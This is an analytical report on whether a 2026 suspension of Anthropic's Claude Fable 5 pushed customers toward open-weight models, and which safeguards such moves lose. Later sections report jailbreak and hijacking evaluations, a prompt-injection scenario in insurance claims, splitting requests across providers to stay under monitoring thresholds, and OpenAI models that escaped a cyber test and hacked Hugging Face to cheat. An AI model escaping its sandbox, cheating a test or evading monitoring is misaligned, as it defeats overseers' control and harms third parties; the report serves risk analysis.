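Corporate payment records show no large-scale departure from Anthropic in June. In Ramp's data, 42.4% of US businesses paid Anthropic that month, up 1.4 percentage points, and 39.5% paid OpenAI, down 0.1. Among firms that bought AI, 5.8% paid a model-serving platform, up from 4.5% in January, and 93.2% of those platform customers also paid Anthropic.

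These records would barely show an 18-day interruption, because a firm counted as a customer if it made one payment in June. Anthropic's gain of 1.4 points was much smaller than its monthly gains of 4 to 6 points earlier in the year, but growth stayed slow long after Fable 5 returned. Ramp's October figure was 44.8%, only 2.4 points higher than four months earlier. This suggests that the suspension was not the main cause of the slowdown, and that Anthropic was running out of new firms to win or facing tougher competition.

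Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the government's restrictions, and then rebounded, according to the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026). July sales were equivalent to $65 billion a year, up from $47 billion in May.

Spending on Vercel's gateway shows a similar dip. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) covers May, its *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026) covers June, and its *AI Gateway Production Index — August 2026* (2026) covers July. Each report gives the growth in total spending and Anthropic's share of that spending, and the last column is calculated from these figures.

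| Month | Growth in all spending | Anthropic's share of spending | Implied growth in spending on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 43% | 65%, up from 61% | 52% |
| June | 27% | 61% | 19% |
| July | 37% | 65% | 46% |

Customers can cut their spending with Anthropic without leaving it. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, so a customer who moved work from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 halved their bill for the same work. If many did so, Anthropic's revenue growth would have slowed even without any work going to another company. The quick rebound fits this explanation better than a lasting loss of customers, although new models and general growth also raised sales in July.

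Open-weight models were already growing on Vercel's gateway before the suspension. Their share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, and DeepSeek's share alone jumped from under 1% to 17% in May. But open-weight models still accounted for less than 4% of spending in June.

### Price after the return

Once customers could buy Fable 5 again, most of them chose something cheaper. In July it made up 8.0% of what Ramp's firms spent on Anthropic, compared with 28.0% for Opus 4.8, according to a breakdown that Willison (2026) published. By late August its share had levelled off at about 11%. Analysts and investors told Hammond that customers chose other models mainly because Fable 5 was expensive and older models could handle most business work. They considered political uncertainty a secondary factor.

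Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, also blamed data-retention rules, which Hammond says the Trump administration imposed. But Anthropic already required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 before the order arrived, and described this as its own policy for detecting misuse. So at least some of the retention rules were unrelated to the suspension.

If so few customers wanted to pay for Fable 5 when they could get it, few would have left Anthropic over losing it for 19 days. It had also been on sale for only three days, so companies had little time to build anything that depended on it. *Quantitative Analysis* summarizes the analysis firm Forrester's view that this limited the direct losses. Customers might react differently if a provider had to withdraw a model they had relied on for a year.

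The clearest signs of customers leaving in July suggest that they went to OpenAI, a closed rival. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by 35% between the start of the quarter and late August, and Hammond's sources credited the launch of GPT-5.6. On July 12 the software developer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI was winning users because of uncertainty over access to Fable 5 (Willison (2026)). The government had lifted its order by then, and Willison was urging Anthropic to keep the model on its subscription plans permanently, so the uncertainty came from Anthropic's pricing and capacity as well as from the recent suspension.

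### What people said they would do

In June, commentators predicted a much larger shift. Zhipu said that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules", and its shares rose by more than 30% in a day (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expected companies and governments to explore models from France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and Chinese labs. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research thought the order would help Chinese open-source models spread. Neither named a customer that had switched.

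The two founders who spoke to Hürriyet Daily News, Oren Michels and Haitham Mengad, were more interested in having several suppliers than in leaving one. Michels, who runs the startup Barndoor AI, said that depending on one frontier model makes a product less reliable, and that companies no longer buy from only one provider. Neither founder said he had left a provider. Some developers tried GLM-5.2, and *Quantitative Analysis* quotes one who built two small programs with it over a weekend for $20 and noticed nothing wrong. Others complained that the model went in circles and doubted itself.

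Security specialists were the group most likely to miss Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Steptoe, security leaders including Alex Stamos published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls because defenders had lost their best models. They wanted the closed models back, and did not say in the letter what they were using in the meantime.

Governments had reason to worry about future orders as well as this one. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, said it was assessing the consequences for its citizens. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said the ban showed the risk of depending on a few powerful AI tools. In South Korea, which was already funding a competition to build Korean-language models,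 the founder of one AI company called for more self-reliance. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity, which would replace one American closed model with another. National models take years to build, so data from June and July can't show whether these governments followed through.

In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), the forecasting company FutureSearch compared its predictions for Anthropic before and after the order. Its central forecast for annual revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. Its estimated chance of a stock market listing before May 21, 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%, mainly because regulators might take longer to review the new risk. FutureSearch thought the order would worry investors more than it would drive away customers, but this is only one forecaster's expectation. Anthropic priced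 its listing in November 2026.

### How all the figures can be right

One small change can produce all of these results. For example, a hypothetical software firm spends $1,000 on Fable 5 in the launch week, buying directly from Anthropic. After the suspension, it sends the same work to Opus 4.8 for $500, and one of its programmers spends $20 trying GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter.

Anthropic's revenue from the firm halves. Ramp still counts the firm as an Anthropic customer, and now also as a user of a model-serving platform. Any labeled work on GitHub shows Opus 4.8 replacing Fable 5. OpenRouter gains GLM traffic but loses no Anthropic traffic, because the firm never bought Claude there. The founder can truthfully tell a reporter that the company is looking at open models.

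The GLM trial accounts for about 4% of the firm's new spending but about a sixth of its tokens. GLM-5.2 cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5, so $20 buys as many tokens as $200 would have bought before. Only that sixth of the work has moved to a less controlled model. The move would count as displacement only if the programmer tried GLM-5.2 because of the suspension, and many programmers would have tried it anyway because a cheap new model was in the news that week.

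A few firms may have moved everything away from Anthropic. But if many had done so and stayed away, Anthropic's spending growth on Vercel probably would not have recovered to 46% in July. The evidence better fits a small and mostly temporary displacement among American businesses than a large or lasting one.

The suspension is much weaker evidence about foreign customers, who had more reason to leave because the order was aimed at them. Ramp covers only US businesses, and neither Hua nor *Quantitative Analysis* separates users by country. Anthropic also couldn't block only foreign nationals, so it disabled the models for everyone. Researchers therefore can't compare foreign customers with Americans who kept Fable 5, which would have been the best way to estimate what foreign customers would have done without the order. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that the government could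 take similar action again, according to Business Standard. If that happens and Anthropic can verify nationality by then, researchers could make that comparison.

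## July to December 2026: why the use of open-weight models kept growing

Claude Fable 5 returned on July 1, but the use of open-weight models kept growing for the rest of the year. In the week of November 23, they handled 78% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Fear of another suspension may explain some of that growth. Customers also had reason to choose these models because they usually cost less and because a company that runs one on its own servers doesn't have to share its data with an AI provider.

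Customers who switch to open-weight models purely to save money don't count as displaced. Switching to keep control of data is harder to classify, but a customer who leaves because a provider has started storing customers' data to catch misuse does count, because the new rule is a safety restriction.

### What each motive predicts

| Motive | When customers should move | Who should move | What should bring them back |
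|---|---|---|---|
| Price | After a cheap model comes out or their bills grow | Heavy users, starting with routine work | A price cut by a closed provider |
| Control of data | After a provider changes its storage rules | Firms with trade secrets or confidential files | A promise not to keep the data |
| Fear of losing access | Soon after a suspension, cut-off or crisis | Those likely to lose access next, such as foreign customers | Very little, since it could happen again |

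Customers' motives also affect what they choose. A customer who wants to save money will take any cheap model that works, including a closed one. A customer worried about data needs a private server or a closed provider that stores nothing. Someone who fears losing access will prefer a model that nobody can withdraw, but may keep it only as a standby.

When companies switched to open-weight models is better evidence of their motives than which companies switched, because one company can have all three motives. Taboga compares open-weight models with open-source software in the 1990s. Some companies adopted that software to avoid depending on a single supplier, but they often also had very large workloads, so they saved a lot on license fees.

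Returns by customers who left are the hardest to observe, because customers rarely stay with any model for long. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old. A firm that moved to an open-weight model in July, for whatever reason, has probably changed models again since.

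### The growth began before the suspension

Chinese models, most of them open-weight, led OpenRouter's token counts by February 2026, four months before the government's order. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 62% of the platform's tokens in a week of January 2026 and 23% in a week of July. In late November, all closed models together had 22%. The definitions differ slightly, but most of the shift in shares on OpenRouter had evidently happened by July. After that, open-weight use grew mainly because total use of the platform grew, from 58 trillion tokens a week in late July to 250 trillion in late November.

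The shift came later on Vercel's gateway. The table combines figures from OpenRouter, Ramp's monthly letters and four accounts of Vercel's data. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) gives open-weight models' share on Vercel for December, Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) gives it for April and June, and *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives it for August. On October 19, heise online (2026) reported that the share had passed 70% for the first time, probably in September.

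| Month | Open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens | Open-weight share of Vercel's tokens | AI-buying firms on Ramp that paid a model-serving platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 31% | 7% | – |
| January 2026 | – | – | 4.5% |
| April | – | 11% | – |
| June | – | 29% | 5.8% |
| July | – | – | 6.1% |
| August | – | 56% | 6.4% |
| September | – | Over 70% | – |
| November | 73% to 78% | – | – |

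The suspension may have had some effect on the open-weight share in Vercel's figures, which rose by 18 points between April and June and by 27 points between June and August. But growth began to speed up with DeepSeek's jump in May, and strong new open-weight models came out in both June and July, so the faster growth over the summer is consistent with all three motives.

Ramp's series is a better test because it counts firms instead of tokens. The share of AI-buying firms that paid a model-serving platform rose by about 0.26 percentage points a month from January to June, and by about 0.3 from June to August. The second figure should be clearly higher if the suspension had frightened many American firms into opening accounts on these platforms. Platforms for cheap open models were already among Ramp's fastest-growing vendors in April, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business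 adoption* (2026). Kharazian's November letter gives no newer figure for the platforms, so this series can't show whether the pace changed in the autumn.

Use of closed models also grew quickly. Multiplying OpenRouter's weekly token totals by the closed models' share gives about 3.7 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and about 55 trillion in the week of November 23, 2026, a roughly 15-fold increase. Open-weight use grew more than a hundredfold over the same period.

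### How few firms used only a platform

In June, 5.8% of the AI-buying firms in Ramp's data paid a model-serving platform, and 96.4% of those firms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The other 3.6% paid neither. They make up about 0.2% of all AI-buying firms (5.8% × 3.6%), or roughly a hundred businesses in a sample of Ramp's size.

Even this small group may include few firms that had left a closed provider. Some may never have been customers of OpenAI or Anthropic, and others may have been buying Claude through the platform.

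The calculation doesn't measure how much work each firm moved. A company could send 90% of its tokens to DeepSeek, keep a few Claude subscriptions and not be counted in the 0.2%. The calculation also misses companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, though download counts give a rough idea of that activity. *The ATOM Report* (2026) puts cumulative downloads of Chinese open models at 1.15 billion by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American ones, and finds that the Chinese total moved ahead in late July 2025. Download counts don't show the number of customers, because one automated system can fetch the same file thousands of times. But the Chinese lead in downloads began nearly a year before the suspension.

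### Price

Price was the main reason for the growth. Agents reread so much text that small differences in price add up, and on OpenRouter their work became the cheapest. In early January, agents' accounts paid an average of $1.00 per million tokens, compared with $0.82 for people's accounts. By the week of November 9, agents' accounts paid $0.12 and people's paid $0.41. Over roughly the same period, agents' share of all tokens rose from about a fifth to 79%.

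Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, about two weeks after Fable 5 came back. Kimi K3 came closer to the best closed models than earlier open-weight models had. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing capacity. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, companies were leaving premium models for cheaper Chinese ones before the release. That week, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter, and none of them were Moonshot's.

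Kimi K3 wasn't even especially cheap. Taboga compares list prices with what it cost to run each model through the same set of tests.

| Model | Type | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the full tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
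| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

Kimi K3 used about 130 million tokens to finish the tests, roughly twice as many as the median model, so comparing prices per token overstates the saving. Grok 4.5, a closed model, was slightly less capable but the cheapest of the six. Customers can therefore save money without giving up a provider's centralized safeguards.

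Businesses told Ramp they were setting company-wide defaults to reduce their use of the most expensive models. Ramp also found that cheaper closed models, such as Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Terra, accounted for most of the growth in volume. In October, 6.3% of American businesses paid SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, up 2.2 percentage points from the previous month. The model-serving platforms together had reached only 3.6% of businesses by August.

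AT&T, the American telecommunications company, routes 40% of its staff's requests to open models, as one would expect if it gives each task to the cheapest model that can do it. If its main concern were losing access to closed models, it would also need an open model that could take over the other 60%.

Industry executives also attribute the growth to cost. Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software company Kong, told Axios that open-weight use had surged because flagship models were "too expensive". Gillin's interviewees talked mostly about cost, and he found that companies were not abandoning frontier models. One interviewee, Dheeraj Pandey of the software company DevRev, said open-weight models were almost as accurate as frontier models on the business tasks his company tested. Several of these executives sell products that run on other companies' models, so they benefit when customers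 accept cheaper ones.

Some of the growth came from work that had never run on an expensive model. Kharazian found that customer service teams' share of classified AI spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and he thinks their chatbots are well suited to cheap, fast models. A company that builds its first support chatbot on DeepSeek increases open-weight use without leaving another provider.

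If price is the main motive, closed providers should be able to keep work by charging less. They cut prices repeatedly from August, and in early October Anthropic cut the price of its small Haiku model by 90%, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Closed models lost most of their share of OpenRouter's tokens in the first half of the year, then roughly held what remained from July to November. This fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it, because open-weight models were also getting cheaper.

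### Control of data

A consultant quoted in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) said companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to Anthropic's 30-day data-retention rule for Fable 5. The consultant was anonymous but works closely with Anthropic, so the remark at least didn't come from a competitor. Companies feared that a provider would learn their methods and build competing products. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Alex Karp of Palantir encouraged this fear in July, but both their companies sell other ways for businesses to use AI. OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train their models on business customers' data.

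The rule covered only Fable and Mythos models, so a worried customer could use Opus 4.8 instead. Many customers did choose Opus, but it also cost half as much, so the rule may not have been their reason. According to Ramp, Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in the month after its return, while GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of those they bought from OpenAI. OpenAI offered businesses zero data retention, meaning it doesn't store their requests and answers, but Sol was also cheaper, so price may explain this difference too.

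OpenAI publicized that offer on August 19. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that lets customers hold stored data themselves. OpenAI's share of American businesses then rose by 1.1 points in September, after barely rising in July and August. The timing is consistent with the data explanation, but OpenAI had also been cutting its prices, and those customers were choosing a closed model in either case.

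The desire to control data is a poor explanation for the growth on OpenRouter and Vercel, because customers there still send their data to another company. Vercel's 29% for June counts only tokens sent to DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu, which serve their own models on the gateway. A company worried about who sees its secrets would be unlikely to send them to DeepSeek. It would more likely run models on private servers, and none of these series covers that use.

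Companies do talk about moving in that direction. Forlini found executives using the term "sovereign AI", which once referred mainly to governments, for a company's control over its own chips, cloud systems and models. Rob Gregory, the chief information security officer at the consulting firm Optiv, warned that companies take on a lot of responsibility when they bring AI in-house. Running a model also takes technical skill, and the company may have to accept weaker results in areas such as coding. These obstacles probably limit such moves to large companies and specialists, including the law and software firms that train their own versions of open-weight models.

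### Fear of losing access outside the United States

Foreign customers had the most reason to worry, especially because the strongest Mythos models remained unavailable to most of them after the government lifted the June order. But none of these data series separates foreign customers from domestic ones.

Okta, which manages employees' logins for companies, found that the share of its customers using only one AI provider fell by 1.2 percentage points from May to June (Okta, 2026). The suspension could have contributed to this fall, but it was ordered only on June 12, when companies were already adding suppliers, and a single monthly change can't show whether they sped up because of it. Okta's figures also leave out models that companies reach through cloud providers or hosting services, so the new suppliers it counted were mostly established AI companies with their own apps.

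Fear is a slightly better explanation for how companies adopted GLM-5.2. In the two weeks after the model's release, the number of customers using it on Vercel's gateway grew much faster than its token count. Many companies connected it but sent it little work, as they would with a backup. But they would do the same if they were only trying it out, and Vercel doesn't report how many kept it connected.

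By the autumn, governments that wanted independence from American companies had more models to choose from. France's Mistral announced its Large 4 model in early October, and Rike and Buchanan judged that it equaled the Chinese models and confirmed Mistral's position as Europe's champion. Mistral was already a leading European developer before June, so the announcement isn't evidence that the suspension created the demand for Large 4.

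National projects also have their own motives. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. It also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori because the language has no commercial market. No American provider sold what the broadcaster needed, so it wasn't switching away from one.

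There are still no public figures on whether the governments that voiced concern in June, or companies in their countries, later moved any work. Fear of losing access may be a strong motive abroad, but the evidence for it is mostly what people said at the time.

### The autumn at OpenAI and Anthropic

Three pieces of news in the autumn gave customers new reasons to doubt the frontier providers. On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did badly in tests of whether it behaved as intended. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers. On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' strongest internal models were too unsafe to release.

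No one lost access to a working model because of these events. If customers reacted, it was because of what the news suggested about the future, as in November 2023.

The share of American businesses that paid each company did not visibly change in response. The figures come from Ramp for August and September and from Kharazian for October.

| Company | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
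| OpenAI | 39.5% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| Anthropic | 43.5% | 43.8% | 44.8% |
| SpaceXAI | 3.5% | 4.1% | 6.3% |

OpenAI made no gains in October, while the share of businesses buying any AI rose by a percentage point. OpenAI had also been nearly flat in July and August, so October is at most a faint sign of trouble. The companies that gained in October, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, both sell closed models.

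The change looks larger in Ramp's token data. OpenAI's share of token spending fell from 44.2% in the week ending September 25, just before the news about Astra, to 35.1% in the week ending October 23, two weeks after the dismissals. Over the same period, Anthropic's share rose from 51.3% to 60.5%.

OpenAI's loss was much smaller when measured in tokens rather than spending. The firms in the sample together bought 37.1% more tokens in the later week, and OpenAI's share of those tokens fell only from 40.2% to 37.2%. Its volume therefore grew by about 27%, while spending on its models fell by about 13% because its average price had fallen by between a third and 42%, depending on which of Ramp's figures one uses. DeepSeek's share of volume rose only from 0.1% to 0.2%, so almost all of the share OpenAI lost went to Anthropic.

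Kharazian's monthly figures show that token spending rose in October, by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. Monthly figures are less erratic than weekly ones, but because the two measures moved in opposite directions, neither is reliable evidence of what customers thought of OpenAI. The most powerful closed models' share of total spending also rose, from 67.7% in September to 69.5% in October.

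Someone looking for an effect could easily misread OpenRouter's weekly rankings. American models handled 21.8 trillion tokens in the week of September 7, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). For the week of October 5, Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026) gives 18.97 trillion for American models, up 17.1% from the week before, and 86.74 trillion for Chinese models, up 51%. The 17.1% increase implies that the American total was only about 16.2 trillion in the week of the Astra news, about a quarter less than three weeks earlier.

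But these totals seem to count only the most popular models. The five leading Chinese models account for 81.8 of the 86.74 trillion tokens, which leaves implausibly few for all the others, and the American and Chinese totals together cover only about 61% of the platform. When a model drops out of the top ranks, its whole volume disappears from its country's total, even if customers use it almost as much as before. The week of October 5 is also a poor test of the dismissals' effect, because OpenAI announced them on the Friday.

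In early October, weekly spending on OpenRouter stopped keeping pace with the number of tokens. OpenRouter suggests that customers had started to manage their costs more carefully, and the price cuts of those weeks would also have reduced spending per token. Customers who left OpenAI for an open-weight model would have lowered the average price too, but the published data doesn't show them separately. Rike and Buchanan list several other events from the week of the Astra news, including the launch of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which they considered exceptional value, and a US government investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

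Customers could still move work to open-weight models because of a safety delay that didn't frighten them, since the delay would give those models time to catch up. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If a provider held back its best models for that long, customers could find an open-weight model as good as any it was selling. The Astra delay was too short to test this, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

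It is too early to judge the effect of the November report. The open-weight share on OpenRouter rose from 73% in the week of November 9 to 78% in the week of November 23, and the report came out on the second day of that week. But use of closed models also grew over the same period, from about 49 trillion tokens to 55 trillion. Ramp had not yet published its November figures in early December.

No customer appears to have said publicly that it cancelled a contract because of any of the three events. In the best-known contract decision of those weeks, SpaceX signed the agreement that kept OpenAI's models in its coding tool on December 2, eight days after the Axios report.

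## Which safeguards are lost when work moves, and which can be kept

The safeguards a customer loses by leaving a closed model depend on who runs the replacement and whether anyone has altered it. Customers who leave to save money lose the same safeguards as those who leave out of fear, if they switch to the same replacement.

The table covers four destinations. It leaves out a weaker model from the same provider, because a customer who falls back on one stays under that provider's protections.

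| Safeguard | Rival's closed model | Open-weight model on a host | Open-weight model on the customer's servers | Altered copy on the customer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Kept, but with the rival's rules | Kept, as the developer trained them | Kept until someone removes them | Often weaker or gone |
| Filters on requests and answers | Kept | Only if the host adds them | Only if the customer adds them | Only if the customer adds them |
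| Account checks | Kept | Up to the host | Staff logins at most | Staff logins at most |
| Monitoring and bans | Kept | Up to the host, and a banned customer can try another one | The customer's own logs | The customer's own logs |
| Incident reporting | Kept | Possible if the host monitors use | Only if the customer reports itself | Only if the customer reports itself |
| Patching | The rival patches for everyone | The host can install a new version | The customer has to install it | The customer has to install it and redo the changes |
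| Withdrawal | Kept | From that host only | Lost | Lost |

Trained refusals are part of the model, so they come with the downloaded parameters. The other protections belong mainly to the service around the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer can filter requests, monitor use and ban people only while it controls access to the model. Publishing the parameters ends that control, and users can often undo the refusals as well.

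A company that runs an open-weight model itself has to supply its own access controls, logging, monitoring and testing, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. A careful company can do this well, and may use its logs to catch a dishonest employee sooner than an outside provider would. The logs don't help if the company's owner is misusing the model.

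Patching and incident reporting are also harder because nobody knows where all the copies are. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out that someone can download a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, the page for *GLM-5.3* showed 410,074 downloads in a month. One automated system can account for many of those downloads, but Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, still could not recall every copy or send every user a fix.

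### Evaluations of open-weight models

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's training. The American reference models answered 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work. One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so the gap may partly reflect how each company trains its models and not only whether it publishes their weights.

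Two later evaluations focused on other things. CAISI tested the programming, science and mathematics skills of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI (2026) measured the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the closest successor to the 2025 safeguard tests. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without extra filters, as a company leaving a closed provider might. CAISI tested Claude and GPT-5.5 with the filters that ordinary customers get.

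GLM-5.2 did much better than the 2025 figures would suggest. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked against it, although in a harder, automated test it was hijacked sooner than the closed American models. But it never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. The 2025 and 2026 tests used different questions, so the improvement can't be measured exactly. CAISI also warns that its results understate how easy misuse is, because it tried only prompts, and anyone who hosts the model can remove its refusals.

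Kimi K3, released in July, was stronger. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The evaluators had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer might get less help with an attack from a stronger American model than from Kimi K3.

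Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The resulting controls seem to have been weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude with its safeguards on.

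Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, a competitor, and designed the comparison themselves. Outside tests support their assessment of GLM-5.3's capabilities but did not measure the bypass rates they reported. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. The model also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

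UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is the newest result and the most worrying for anyone who relies on restricted access. It found that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to approved users since June, but Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters in November.

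In July, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It now thinks the gap has broadly held. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3. If the gap persists, restricting a closed model delays public access to the same hacking ability by roughly half a year, even if no customer leaves because of the restriction. Defenders can use that time to fix flaws. These estimates cover only cyber skills, and UK AISI cautions against extending them to other abilities.

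### What a provider misses when customers use several

When a customer uses several AI providers, each one sees only part of what the customer is doing. Suppose three providers each review any account that makes ten suspicious requests in a week. A customer could send six such requests to each provider that week, 18 in total, without triggering a review.

There is some evidence that combining models can be dangerous even when each one is safe by itself. In a 2024 experiment, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found that a person using a strong, well-guarded model together with a weak, poorly guarded one could complete harmful tasks far more often than with either alone. They did not measure whether monitoring would have caught the misuse.

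The nearest real example is the extraction of training data from American models. MeriTalk reports that on September 8, 2026, three US agencies warned that six Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Spreading the work over four families of models may have helped the campaigns last that long. But Anthropic had already found thousands of fraudulent accounts by itself, so the campaigns were also big enough for a single provider to notice. No published study appears to compare how quickly providers detect customers who use one vendor with how quickly they detect those who use several.

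A provider's partial view matters little for an honest company, because the company can send all its requests through one internal gateway and keep complete logs. Those logs give it a better picture of its own staff than any provider has. Routing services also see requests to many models. OpenRouter, the largest one in the data on open-weight use, has belonged to the payments company Stripe since August, according to Gillin. Stripe already looks for fraud across many merchants, and a similar approach might detect misuse across models, if customers accepted that much scrutiny of their requests. Alternatively, providers could warn each other about suspicious accounts. The House committees recommend more sharing of threat information.

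### When losing a safeguard does no harm, or helps

Most companies would lose little by giving up a provider's misuse filters, because they use AI for jobs like the ones the House committees list, such as summarizing customer records and routing support tickets.

A badly defended model can harm even these companies, because the attacker may be an outsider. Take the car insurer whose clerks summarize accident claims. A fraudster could hide instructions in a claim, and an agent that obeys them might approve the payment or send out other customers' files. The insurer therefore needs a model that resists hijacking, and the evaluations suggest that open-weight models differ greatly in how well they do. DeepSeek's R1-0528 would have been a poor choice in 2025, while GLM-5.2 looks much safer.

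Safeguards can also block the people they should protect. In July 2026, some OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Hugging Face tried to analyze the intrusion with frontier models, which meant sending them real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker.

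Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, running on its own hardware, to process more than 17,000 recorded events. The company said this took hours instead of the usual days. None of the sensitive data left its servers.

This is the best-documented case of a safety restriction pushing a customer to a less controlled model. The customer explained why it moved, and price had nothing to do with it. The move also did good, because the lost filter had been blocking a legitimate defense. One incident doesn't show how common this is, and a company whose business is hosting open-weight models could switch to one unusually easily.

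Depending on one provider also carries risks. UK AISI considers it a benefit of open-weight models that no provider can change or withdraw them once they are in use. For a hospital that relies on a model to sort urgent messages, keeping a backup that no provider can withdraw is a safety measure.

### An illustrative estimate of the harm

The harm from displacement can be roughly estimated as

customers × displaced share × risky share × lost protection

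The displaced share is the fraction of customers that the shock moves to a less controlled model. The risky share is the fraction of those who would use it to cause serious harm. Lost protection is the chance that the old safeguards would have stopped a harmful user and the new arrangement won't. The result is the number of harmful users who get through because of the shock.

All the numbers in this example and the table are invented. With a million customers, a displaced share of 2%, a risky share of 0.1% and lost protection of 50%, the result is 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 10. The table changes one percentage at a time and keeps the other two at these values.

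| Factor | Low value | High value | Harmful users who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced share | 0.5% | 5% | 2.5 to 25 |
| Risky share | 0.001% | 1% | 0.1 to 100 |
| Lost protection | 20% | 90% | 4 to 18 |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the factor with the widest plausible range matters most. That factor is the risky share, because nobody has published how many of a frontier provider's customers would do serious harm if they could. There is at least a rough estimate of displacement on OpenRouter in June 2026, and the evaluations give some idea of how much protection is lost.

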